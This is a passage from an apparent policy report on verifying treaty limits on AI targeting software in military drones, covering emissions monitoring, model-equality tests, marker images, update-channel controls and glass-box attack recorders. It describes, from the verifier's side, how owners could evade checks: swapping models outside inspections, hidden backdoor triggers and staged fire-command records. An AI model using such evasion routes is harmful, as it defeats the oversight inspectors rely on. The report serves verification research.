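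A drone in the field would be much harder to monitor. As the team added noise to one program's signal, the score fell from over 99 percent to 95 and then to 67, and an airbase has radars and possibly jammers that could also add noise. Running an operating system also made detection harder. On a board running Linux, an intrusion had to last about 800 instructions, instead of 200, before the monitoring system could detect it reliably. The dictionary needs examples of nearly everything the program normally does, and a program with 20 nested yes-or-no choices has over a million possible paths. A drone that runs a vision model probably has a multicore processor, a type the team left to future research.

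Fine-tuning poses a more basic problem. Khan and colleagues monitored signals that depend mainly on the sequence of instructions the processor carries out, and a fine-tuned model normally performs the same multiplications in the same order, with different numbers. The sensor might therefore detect almost no change after the drones were fine-tuned to find launchers. Nobody appears to have tested this on a targeting model, and Mittelsteadt himself lists machine learning among the questions that need study. The method looks more promising for the code that makes the drones wait for the operator, but it can detect altered code only when that code runs, so an autonomous mode that stays off until a war begins would produce no signal in peacetime.

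In *AuthEM*, Yilmaz, Khan and colleagues tried a related method on three commercial chips of a kind used in cars. Their work also had DARPA funding, and they work for a company in this business. They found that signals drift with age, temperature and small faults in the chip's clock, and they compensated by blurring the recordings slightly, which loses some detail. With a probe held close to the chip, switching on the neighbouring boards made little difference. Chips running identical code gave clearly different signals, even when they were from the same product family. This could help inspectors notice a replaced processor, but it means a fleet with three kinds of processor would need at least three baseline profiles.

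The owner would have its own reason to object, because a rival's sensor mounted beside a drone's processor could be an excellent spying device. Yilmaz and colleagues mention that researchers have used the kind of signals such a sensor would pick up to extract cryptographic keys.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Customers of AI companies face a problem similar to inspectors'. They pay to use a particular language model over the internet, but they see only the answers. The company could save money by running a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one.

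Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this. They took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked a model to continue each one about ten times. They did the same with a copy they knew to be genuine. Answers vary even when the model is the same, so the test asks whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from one source differ among themselves:

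D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions where both answers have the same word or word fragment. A is the genuine model and B is the model under test. If A and B are the same model, D should be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues set their test's threshold so that an unchanged model would fail 5 percent of the time. The test then had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting models that someone had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden mark). It always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except when both belonged to the Llama family, where the chance was about 75 percent. When the researchers tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published model.

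In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model on computer code and tested it only with Wikipedia fragments. After one pass through the new data, the test still had a better than even chance of detecting the change. If vision models behave the same way, inspectors could detect retraining with harmless pictures, without showing a rival images of their own camouflaged launchers.

Later studies have made the 2024 figures look optimistic. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as more or less randomness in its answers, and a test that compares everything with one reference copy may wrongly flag these differences as fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for them. It measures how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, and adjusts one randomness setting so that the batch as a whole looks typical.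 It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

Across 26 services that appeared honest, this method raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. The company also simulated dishonest services that sent one request in ten to another model. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69 percent chance of catching them in 13 of 16 cases. In one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same size from the same family, the chance was zero even with twice as many requests. That substitute is probably the closest of the 16 to a retrained military model. Gao's test, adapted to allow for the same honest variation, caught none of these dishonest services in the cases where the company compared the methods.

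These results come from a company promoting its own method. Inspectors would more often face a model that had been completely replaced than one replaced for only one answer in ten, and a complete replacement should be easier to detect. But *API-TAIL* needs a copy of the claimed model's weights to score the answers, and no armed force would give those to a rival.

Inspectors could avoid this by comparing a model with its own earlier answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the model's two most likely next words are almost tied. With randomness at its lowest setting, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find such prompts, they send each candidate three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. Later they send the same prompts again and check whether the mix of answers has shifted. They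 tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that also use only the model's answers.

The method's sensitivity would complicate an inspection. Chauvin and colleagues note that a different processor or software library can also affect a model's answers, so a maintenance crew might set off the alarm without changing the weights. The system's owner may also be unaware of a change. They cite faults at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to one of its models.

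A cheater might also run the declared model during inspections and another one the rest of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this with questions that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't tell when someone is testing. Inspectors testing a drone in person would find it harder to hide what they are doing. A pass also shows only that the answers in that sample matched, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that it does not certify honest service.

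### From sentences to pictures of vehicles

A vision model on a drone takes in pictures and returns labels or boxes, so the error rates for language models don't apply to it. The basic design still works, and inspectors don't need ten answers to each question, because a vision model usually returns the same answer for the same picture.

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) developed a test of this kind for image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. The test uses pictures called *markers* that are close to the line between two categories, where a small change in the weights is likely to change the label. The model's owner keeps the markers secret, records the labels the model gives them before sending it out, and later shows them to the device. If any label is different, someone has altered the model. In principle there are no false alarms, as long as the original model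 always gives the same answers.

If each marker has a probability p of changing its label after an alteration, the chance of noticing with s markers is:

c = 1 − (1 − p)^s

For a 99 percent chance of detecting a software change, inspectors would need seven markers if half of them change and 459 if only one in a hundred does. The paper rounds these down to six and 458. Even 459 pictures would take less than a minute at ten a second, so the number is unlikely to be an obstacle.

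Choosing markers is harder when the two sides don't trust each other. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the tester built the model and wants to know whether an outsider has interfered with it. In an arms inspection, the suspect is the model's owner. The owner's technicians could save every picture that inspectors show the drone in March, along with its answers, and have them ready for the June inspection. The inspectors therefore need new pictures each time, but then they have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones.

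A reference copy of the March model could be kept on a computer at the base, under seals from both sides. At each visit, inspectors would show the same new pictures to the sealed copy and the drones and compare the results, without ever taking the weights home. Baker and colleagues propose small, jointly secured computing clusters for a similar purpose in data centres. One locked room is easier to protect than 1,000 drones, although the seals would have to survive months in the owner's custody.

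The test pictures would not detect every change to a model. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a face-recognition model that other researchers had secretly trained to respond to a hidden cue. Its accuracy on normal pictures fell by an average of only 2.35 percent. Markers are meant to detect such slight shifts, but an inspector cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers to every test picture, even if they would label other pictures differently. Legitimate engineering changes could also trigger the test, because compressing a model to fit a drone's processor may change some of its labels.

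### Which changes inspectors would notice

The table applies these methods to five changes in the drone fleet. The entries are rough judgements and assume that the owner has not falsified the readings.

| Change | Hash or attestation | Emissions | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Yes, if the hash covers them | Probably not | Usually |
| Lower confidence cut-off | Yes, if the hash covers the settings | Probably not | Yes, if inspectors see the operator's screen |
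| Code no longer waits for the operator | Yes | Perhaps, once the new code runs | Only if the test includes a firing decision |
| Same model adapted to a new processor | Yes, though harmless | Probably, though harmless | Sometimes, though harmless |
| Extra drones that the owner never declared | No | No | No |

Even where the answer is yes, inspectors learn only that something has changed, not whether the drones have become more dangerous.

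Checking declared drones doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues treat verifying known computers and finding hidden ones as separate tasks, because proving that known computers do what their owner claims doesn't rule out a hidden data centre. Drones should be easier to hide than a data centre, since 50 of them could sit switched off in an ordinary warehouse. The researchers suggest intelligence work, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. How well these methods work depends largely on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

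### Sixty-one mismatches a year

If the owner updates the fleet every six days, the hash of the drones' software will change about 61 times a year. If all 1,000 drones report every change, inspectors will receive about 61,000 mismatches a year even if the owner keeps every promise. If each update takes a day to install across the fleet, the drones will be running two different versions on about one day in six.

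Inspectors who visited every 20 days would get the same result, because the owner would have replaced the software at least three times since they last recorded it. The old hash would never match, so they would learn nothing from a mismatch. A statistical test with a 5 percent error rate would add false alarms, failing about three drones in a sample of 59 even if nobody had changed anything.

A forbidden version could go out as one of the 61 updates, and inspectors could not identify it from its hash alone. Reading drones more often or more accurately would not help. Inspectors would need to know which hash to expect before each update reached the fleet, and they could learn that only from the people who build and approve the software.

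## Monitoring the update channel

If the owner of the 1,000 drones sent inspectors the hash of each new software version before installing it, the inspectors would need to ask questions only when a drone's hash wasn't on the list of declared versions. But the list would be worth little without evidence that no undeclared software had reached the drones. To get that evidence, the rival would have to watch the update channel, from the computers that train a model to the cable or radio link that puts it on a drone.

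### From the training cluster to the drone

Engineers train a new model on a cluster, a group of linked computers with specialised chips. A build server packs the model's weights and the control software into one file. Officials approve the file, and someone signs it with a private key. The file travels to the bases over a network or radio link, or technicians load it at a depot. On each drone, an installer program checks the signature and replaces the old version.

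| Point in the channel | What an outside party could observe if the owner cooperates | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Number of chips, power use, network traffic | Which jobs will end up on a weapon |
| Build server | Hash and size of each finished file | What the file does |
| Signing key | Number and timing of signatures | What the signed files do |
| Delivery link | Timing and size of transfers | What the encrypted files contain |
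| Depot | Which drones come in, and which file each one gets | Whether drones change anywhere else |
| Installer | Which version is now on the drone | Whether another version is about to follow |

Monitoring early in the update channel gives inspectors the most warning, perhaps weeks, but most of the work on a training cluster never reaches a weapon. At the drone, inspectors can identify exactly which file arrived, but by then the file is ready to use.

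The signing key is probably the best single thing to monitor, because every approved update must be signed with it before delivery. Careful organisations keep such a key in a tamper-resistant device that signs updates without releasing it. The rival could ask for a sealed counter on that device to record each signature. If the counter recorded 62 signatures in a year and the owner had declared 61 updates, the owner would have to account for the extra one. The counter wouldn't show what was in the signed files, though, and inspectors would also need to be sure that the drones accept no other key. That depends on trusting hardware that the owner controls, which was already the main difficulty with remote attestation.

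### Notice and a waiting period

The mildest option is to ask for notice of updates. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, though neither needed the other's permission to launch. The notice made it less likely that either would mistake a test for an attack.

For a software update, the owner would send the hash, a list of the parts affected and a short description, and then wait. The waiting period, W, has to cover the time the rival needs to evaluate the update (E) and respond to it (R):

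W ≥ E + R

If the rival needs one day to evaluate an update and two days to scatter its launchers, a waiting period (W) of three days is enough. But one day allows little more than reading the update's description. If the rival wants two weeks of trials to find out whether the model has become better at spotting launchers, W rises to 16 days. The owner could still release an update every six days, because the waiting periods can overlap. Two or three finished versions would usually be in the queue, and each would be at least 16 days old when it reached a drone.

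Giving notice adds little burden beyond the delay. Its main weakness is that a government planning a surprise attack would not give it. Requiring notice still helps, because an unfamiliar hash could otherwise be explained as any of 61 routine updates. Under the requirement, an unannounced version breaks the treaty whatever the software does, so inspectors don't have to prove that the drones have become more dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, too.

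### Leaving a sealed copy

The rival needs the software itself, not just a description, to run two weeks of trials. Before installing each version, the owner could therefore deposit a copy in a room that both sides have sealed. Inspectors would check that the copy had the announced hash. At 50 megabytes each, a year's 61 files would take up only about three gigabytes.

Inside the room, the rival could test the copy without taking it away. The room would also reduce the risk, mentioned earlier, that inspectors who show a model pictures of their own camouflaged launchers may teach its owner what to look for. They could load the pictures onto a sealed computer, run the test there and then erase the pictures. The owner would want the computer to reveal as little as possible about the model. Baker and colleagues propose that such tests at first report only whether a system complies, because every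 extra figure could reveal more about the model.

Both sides would have to trust the computer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a feature of some AI chips that runs only code both parties have approved and hides the data from each of them. They warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so tests run in a secure room could still give unreliable results.

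The owner's strongest objection is that the room would hold every version of its targeting software, so a thief who got in would gain far more than from one captured drone. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive records with measures including encryption, storage on the owner's territory and early deletion. Early deletion conflicts with the need to compare each version with the original baseline, but the parties could keep the baseline and the latest few versions and delete the rest, keeping only their hashes.

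### A log that devices must consult

Apple already runs a working version of the next option. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of each release of its server software in a public *transparency log*. It can add entries to the log but can't secretly remove them. Apple also publishes the software for outside researchers to examine. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. If Apple secretly set up a server running unlogged software to read one customer's requests, that customer's phone wouldn't use it.

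In such logs, a computer commonly hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Changing an old entry also changes the root, so two governments that both keep the root can tell whether someone has rewritten the history. A log of 61 releases a year would have 610 entries after a decade. A drone that held the root could check that an update was among them using ten other hashes, or 320 bytes. The update file could include these hashes, so the drone wouldn't need a connection to check.

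Monitoring the update channel would be cheap and would make it hard for the owner to give one squadron a special version without an entry in the log. The rival would also see any sudden rush of updates during a crisis.

Apple's scheme works because the phone and the server have different owners, and the phone's owner wants the check to succeed. A drone and the servers that update it belong to the same government, so no outsider's device can refuse an unlogged version. Researchers can also read the software Apple publishes, whereas a military log would contain only hashes. For arms control, the log would mainly be a tamper-proof list of what the owner declared, and inspectors would still have to compare it with real drones.

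### A second signature

The rival could also hold its own signing key, and the installer would then accept only files signed by both governments. The rival wouldn't need to see the file. It could sign the file's hash once the owner had deposited a copy and the waiting period had ended.

Britain and the United States shared control of Thor missiles in a similar way from 1959 to 1963. British crews operated the American missiles, which needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. But the two countries were allies and expected to fight on the same side. Requiring a second signature on drone updates would let a rival block the drones' owner from repairing them.

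The treaty could limit the rival's power to delay updates. A jointly built machine might sign each update automatically at the end of the waiting period unless the rival objected. If the rival were allowed four objections a year, each lasting 14 days, it could hold up updates for at most 56 days a year. Those days could fall in the middle of a crisis, however, and few defence ministries would consider that a minor drawback.

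Scher and Thiergart discuss a related scheme for AI chips, in which an international regulator issues each chip a licence for a limited time or amount of computing and renews it if the owner has followed the rules. Such a licence would be even harder to accept for a weapon, because the regulator could disable the weapon by not renewing its licence. If a second signature never arrives, the drone keeps flying with its old software.

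Co-signing is the only one of these schemes that would stop an update as well as report it. It works only if the installer enforces the requirement for both signatures, so the rival must again trust a component that the owner holds. Until the two sides can agree on such a component, co-signing requires the largest political concession and gives the rival little more assurance than a log.

### Updating only at a monitored depot

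Governments have much more experience watching a gate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile, and could X-ray containers large enough to hold one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both countries accepted a permanent foreign presence at a sensitive site because the inspectors worked at one agreed place and had a narrow purpose.

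The owner would remove remote updating from the drones. Each drone would store its model and firing code in memory that technicians could change only through a port behind a sealed panel, and they would open the panel only at a monitored depot. Seals are impractical for most parts of a working drone, but they would suit this panel because nobody needs to open it to fly the drone. Inspectors at the depot would record each drone and the hash of the file it received.

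The depot would also limit how fast the fleet could change. Suppose 50 altered drones are enough to matter, and the rival needs three days to evaluate a warning and scatter its launchers. If K is the number of drones that matters, the largest safe number of updates a day is:

N = K / (E + R)

Here that is 50 divided by three, rounded down to 16 drones. If the first drone with an undeclared file raised the alarm, at most 48 would have changed by the time the launchers had moved. With radio updates and inspections at the bases, the same example had no safe inspection interval. The depot gains time because each drone must be physically handled to change its software.

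Under this rule, updating every drone at 16 a day would take 63 days, so the owner could complete fewer than six full updates a year instead of 61. If each trip kept a drone away from its base for five days, about 80 drones would be absent at any time. The rule would bring back the kind of delay that the US Navy has spent years removing from its mine-hunting drones.

Some data, such as the permitted area, also has to change before every flight and would have to stay outside the sealed memory. The target library is a harder case, because an owner that agreed to seal it would have to send its drones to the depot whenever an enemy fielded a new vehicle.

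Staffing looks manageable by comparison. One depot would need 30 inspectors, while similar teams at all 20 bases would need 600. The Votkinsk account's analysis of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Inspectors from international bodies relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. A depot could use both the parties' own inspectors and remote monitoring.

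Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior engineer in advanced AI earns $500,000 to $3 million. Salaries for a depot team of 30 would therefore total $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year if everyone were paid as an inspector, and $15 million to $90 million if everyone were paid as a senior AI engineer. Recording serial numbers and hashes doesn't require AI specialists, so most of the team could be paid as inspectors.

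The depot seems best suited to systems that change slowly and matter a great deal, such as long-range missiles or missile-defence interceptors. An army that updates its drones every week would probably refuse it.

### Watching the data centres

Most published work on verifying AI concerns an earlier stage of the update channel, where companies and governments train models. Baker and colleagues propose a way to verify work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Monitoring devices would record the data that passes between the chips or the power they draw, and a computer trusted by both sides would then repeat parts of the work to check that the owner had described it correctly. Scher and Thiergart examine how to confirm that known data centres are not being used for large training runs.

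Fine-tuning a small recognition model for a drone takes far less computation than these thresholds. Two thousand chips running for 60 days perform 120,000 chip-days of work. If eight chips can fine-tune the model in a day, the job takes eight chip-days, or 1/15,000 as much. A system that accounted for 99 percent of the work on those 2,000 chips would still leave 20 chip-days unexplained every day, enough for two such jobs.

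Lowering the threshold would soon bring inspectors into people's homes. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have as much computing power as 33 H100s, a leading AI chip of a few years ago. To verify how a state used tens of AI chips, inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had assembled 100 gaming processors. The working paper concedes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses and that whistleblowers would probably be little help at that scale.

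Retraining can also finish before the monitors report. Baker and his colleagues estimate that the cost of most of their methods rises about in proportion to their speed. Checking every three days instead of every 90 would therefore cost roughly 30 times as much, and a one-day fine-tune might still finish between checks.

The two reports also contain little about the places where armed forces train their models. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping monitored AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors don't learn unrelated secrets. This is sensible if the aim is to limit the most powerful general models, but a rival worried about targeting software would most want to see a computer room at a military laboratory. Their study excludes autonomous weapons, so this is more a limit on how far their proposals apply here than a fault in them.

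Data-centre monitoring is more useful for the large general-purpose models on command networks. A state can't train one of those on a few desktop computers, and advance warning of a much better one could be valuable. Monitoring would still not detect one model being swapped for another.

### Could network traffic reveal new weights?

Moving a large model leaves a clearer trace. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to the outside. The slow connections would prevent groups from efficiently sharing a large training run, but the groups could still run models that answer questions in text. Inspectors could check the arrangement with cameras and visits, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre, and mention that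 both sides could jointly monitor the traffic in and out.

The same idea could reveal the arrival of a new model if the model is large enough. Sending 1,000 users 50 word fragments a second each, at about four bytes per fragment, takes 1.6 megabits a second. If the treaty capped the connection at that speed in both directions, a one-terabyte model would take 58 days to arrive. The drones' 50-megabyte model would take about four minutes, and its transfer would look much like ordinary traffic.

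A bandwidth limit could work for a command centre that runs a very large model, because a terabyte of new weights would stand out from the questions people normally send. Inspectors would learn little from it about small military models. The limit would also restrict legitimate work with images and video, which commanders need. A foreign government that recorded a command centre's traffic would learn when the centre's staff were busy, which could be a warning of war.

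### One model in the cloud or a thousand on board

Where a model runs affects how quickly its owner can replace it and how easily a rival can check it. If all 1,000 drones relied on a model in one data centre, inspectors would have only one installation to examine, but an administrator could replace the model for every drone within minutes. If each drone carried its own model, four technicians with cables would need more than 83 hours to update them all.

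In its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI chose to provide its models through the cloud. It said it would not supply them for "edge devices", meaning computers on the weapon itself, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. OpenAI reasons that a weapon making its own decisions in battle must carry its model on board, because an enemy could cut its connection to a data centre. The company also plans to run and update classifiers, which are programs that screen how people use a model.

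Critics think the cloud and the weapon are too hard to separate for this to work. Transformer describes drones in Ukraine that use a small vision model on a very cheap computer to decide whether something is a target, while other processing happens in the cloud. It also cites reporting that a cloud model could prepare every step of an attack short of pulling the trigger. A rival would need to inspect both the drones, to find the vision model, and the data centre, to find the software that sends them out.

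OpenAI's terms are also meant to restrict what its own government does with its models, not to satisfy Russia or China. If a treaty adopted a cloud-only rule, inspectors would still have to visit bases to confirm that drones carried no capable model. They would also have to monitor the classifiers, like any other settings around a model.

A transparency log would work better for software that runs in the cloud than for software on drones, because inspectors would have only a few servers to compare with the log. But the log would have to list each new version before it went into use, since an entry made at the same moment would give the rival only a few minutes' warning.

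### Who can change a deployed model?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in court about whether the company could alter its AI model, Claude, once the armed forces were using it. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. After Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, the government declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

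The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the government warned in a March filing that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations. Anthropic (2026) responded in an appeal brief dated 22 April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company argued it had no view into a deployed model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

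The government later gave up most of its claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to a model deployed in a national security system. The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. One monitoring program in the government version scored the risk of each user's request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't affect the model.

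The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, in a separate case under another law. It held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority noted that the company admits to building restrictions into Claude. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a litigation summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026).

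The two rulings can be reconciled because they address different stages of the vendor's control. The California court found that the company could not access an installed copy, while the Washington court worried about how the company designs the model before it is installed. A vendor's influence therefore comes mostly through the versions it builds, and the customer decides when to install them. A foreign inspector watching the customer's servers would see when a new version arrived but not what the vendor had trained it to refuse.

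Even a government buying AI from a domestic supplier may be unable to settle its doubts about that supplier. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its argument about whether the company could be trusted. A rival that receives a hash and a one-line description of an update will know much less.

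Versions of a model that share a name can behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security users, and the model refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency considered the refusals malicious. A treaty declaration that a command network "runs Claude" would therefore be too vague, and the parties would need to record the exact version and the safeguards around it. Defence contractors also build the model into their own products, so a change to it can reach the armed forces through several suppliers.

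### The case against making soldiers wait

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery should have tried to intercept it. US congressional auditors later found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, during which a small timing error had grown so large that the system looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Army had released corrected software nine days before the attack, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after.

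Wartime transport caused that delay. Under a treaty with a 16-day waiting period, the crew would have gone without the correction even if it had been delivered the day it was released. Any officer defending a waiting period will hear the good objection that the owner would know about a fault and have the fix ready, but still send people out with the old software. If the drones needed 12 security fixes a year and the waits didn't overlap, the fleet would spend 192 days a year with a weakness its owner could have repaired.

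Notices would also help a rival find the weakness an update repairs. A rival notified that an update affects navigation knows where to look, and an expert who can compare the old and new versions can often work out what the engineers repaired. Keeping the deposited copy sealed prevents that comparison, but the notice still reveals which part of the system changed.

The owner may also be at war with someone else. A country adapting its drones as quickly as Ukraine does could not wait for a third government to study its changes. That government might even be friendly with the enemy. If updates required its signature as well as the owner's, it could help the enemy by delaying approval.

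The objection rules out the second signature for any weapon that a country expects to use soon, and it makes a long wait for every update unrealistic. It is weaker against sending only a hash when an update goes out, with no wait and no description. Sending the hash would reveal how often the owner updates its drones, but it wouldn't delay repairs.

### Emergency updates

A common reply is to allow an emergency exception, under which the owner could install an urgent fix at once, notify the rival within 24 hours, deposit a copy and explain the reason later. This would answer most of the complaint about security patches, but a government planning a surprise attack would also claim an emergency. If notice took one day, evaluation another and scattering launchers two more, the rival would be ready four days after the update, while an attacker could act on the first day.

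A yearly limit on emergencies would discourage careless use of the exception, but an attacker needs only one. The treaty could instead allow immediate changes only to certain parts, such as encryption, navigation and radio software, and keep the waiting period for weights, target libraries and firing code. Inspectors could check this if each part had its own hash. The rule would allow many ordinary security patches through quickly, but it would not have covered the fix needed at Dhahran, where the fault was in the software that tracked incoming missiles.

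The parties could also limit how many weapons receive an emergency fix before the waiting period ends. The owner might install any such fix on up to 48 drones immediately and on the rest after the wait. A rival that considers 50 altered drones the danger point could accept that. The other 952 drones would have a known fault in the meantime, but the owner could ground them or use them for less dangerous work. Of the possible exceptions, this is probably the most workable in peacetime. The limit would have to apply to the total across all emergencies still under review, since several small exceptions could otherwise add up to a large one.

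The rival also needs a way to respond to a declared emergency. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with questions, perhaps through a standing commission of experts, and investigating more closely if the answers are unsatisfactory. In extreme cases, they would let the inspecting side demand that suspect computers be switched off. For drones, this would mean grounding the repaired aircraft until inspectors had tested the deposited copy. An owner at peace might agree to a grounding of a few days.

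An owner at war would not, because it repaired the drones to fly them. It would probably suspend the waiting periods for the whole fleet, and its rival would then have to treat every model on board as unknown. The deposited copies could still help investigators work out later which software the drones were running when they attacked.

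## Checking conduct after the fact

Hashes, test pictures and monitored depots help verify a fleet's *capability*, which its owner can change overnight. Inspectors could instead verify *conduct*, meaning what a weapon did in a particular attack. New software can't change what happened in a past attack, so inspectors only need authentic evidence about it.

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but thinks inspectors may still be able to verify that an accountable person decided on each use of force. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from the NATO-affiliated centre JAPCC, gives another reason to look at conduct: the military character of some unmanned systems will probably become apparent only in use.

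Inspectors also wouldn't have to interpret a model, the difficulty that Fujimoto and Benz raised. They would watch a video and compare some times.

### One attack, step by step

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to check conduct after the fact, which Altmann developed further in his 2024 article. States would register every remotely operated weapon with a treaty body. Each control console and weapon would carry a *glass box*, a small recorder whose hardware and software are open to examination. The full recordings would stay with the state.

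Suppose the owner of the 1,000 drones is at war, and one drone fires a missile at a truck.

1. At 14:03:10 the operator selects the truck on the screen. The console works only with physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. At 14:03:18 the operator presses the fire button. The console saves a recording of the moments around the command, including what the operator saw, the commands given and a camera view of the operator's hands.
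3. The console's glass box hashes this recording and attaches the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the result a *use of force identifier*.
4. At 14:03:20 the missile leaves the drone. The drone's glass box detects the launch and stores the time, with a hash of the drone's own data.
5. At 14:03:21 the console's identifier reaches the drone by radio, and the drone's glass box stores a copy.
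6. Three weeks later, inspectors visit the base, check the glass boxes and copy the hashes and times.
7. Nine months later, the treaty body asks for the original recordings, hashes them again and compares the results with the hashes it already has.

| When | What the owner holds | What the treaty body holds | What the treaty body can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the attack | Full recordings | Nothing | Nothing |
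| Three weeks later | Full recordings | Hashes and times | This console and drone were in contact, and the command came two seconds before the launch |
| Nine months later | Full recordings | Hashes, times and copies of the recordings | What the operator saw and did, and whether anyone has altered the recordings |

Altmann expects the delay before the last step to be months, probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer help an enemy. In the 2013 paper's proposal, the treaty body could request recordings only when it had evidence of a violation. Altmann would also let it request recordings of attacks picked at random.

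Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but they overlook the launch times. Each drone's launch times would show how often the owner attacks and how heavily it uses its fleet, although the three-week delay makes that information less valuable.

### Which forgeries would fail

If the owner's staff later cut five seconds from the video because the operator's screen had frozen, the shortened recording would no longer match the hash that inspectors collected. The match would also fail if the staff changed the operator's identity or handed over a recording of a different attack.

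Suppose the drone chose the truck and fired by itself at 14:03:20, and someone pressed the button five seconds later to create a record. The console would stamp the command 14:03:25, too late to have caused the launch.

This check needs accurate clocks. If the console's clock ran ten seconds slow, the late command would be stamped 14:03:15 and would seem to come before the launch. Inspectors could test the clocks when they visit, but it might be better for the drone's glass box to log the fire command as it arrives, so that one clock times both events.

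A compliant attack could also look suspicious. If jamming broke the radio link just after launch, the console's identifier would never reach the drone, and the drone's glass box would hold no proof of contact. The treaty body would have to decide how many such missing records to excuse in a war where both sides jam constantly.

A hash protects a recording from tampering only after the hash has been computed. Before then, the owner could stage the scene, with an operator's hands resting on the controls while a program sends the command. Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave an order is difficult, and aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. The video would at least show whether an operator studied each target for half a minute or approved a new one every two seconds.

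### Weapons that don't come back

Many attack drones explode when they hit the target, which would also destroy a glass box on board. In Altmann's variant for these weapons, the drone sends its information to the control station just before the attack. The station then computes and stores both hashes, and inspectors collect them there.

This gives weaker evidence because both hashes come from the same station, while in the standard version a cheater has to make two separate machines agree. The recording also stops before the flight ends. If a drone lost contact a kilometre from its target and then picked a different vehicle, the record would still show the operator's original choice.

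### What a wreck can show

Investigators can also collect evidence that the owner doesn't control. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that traditional arms control focuses on how states make and acquire weapons. That makes sense for nuclear weapons, which need special materials, but less sense for autonomous weapons, since hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He proposes that investigators look for signs of autonomy in combat and examine the drones they recover. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers, so there are many wrecks to examine.

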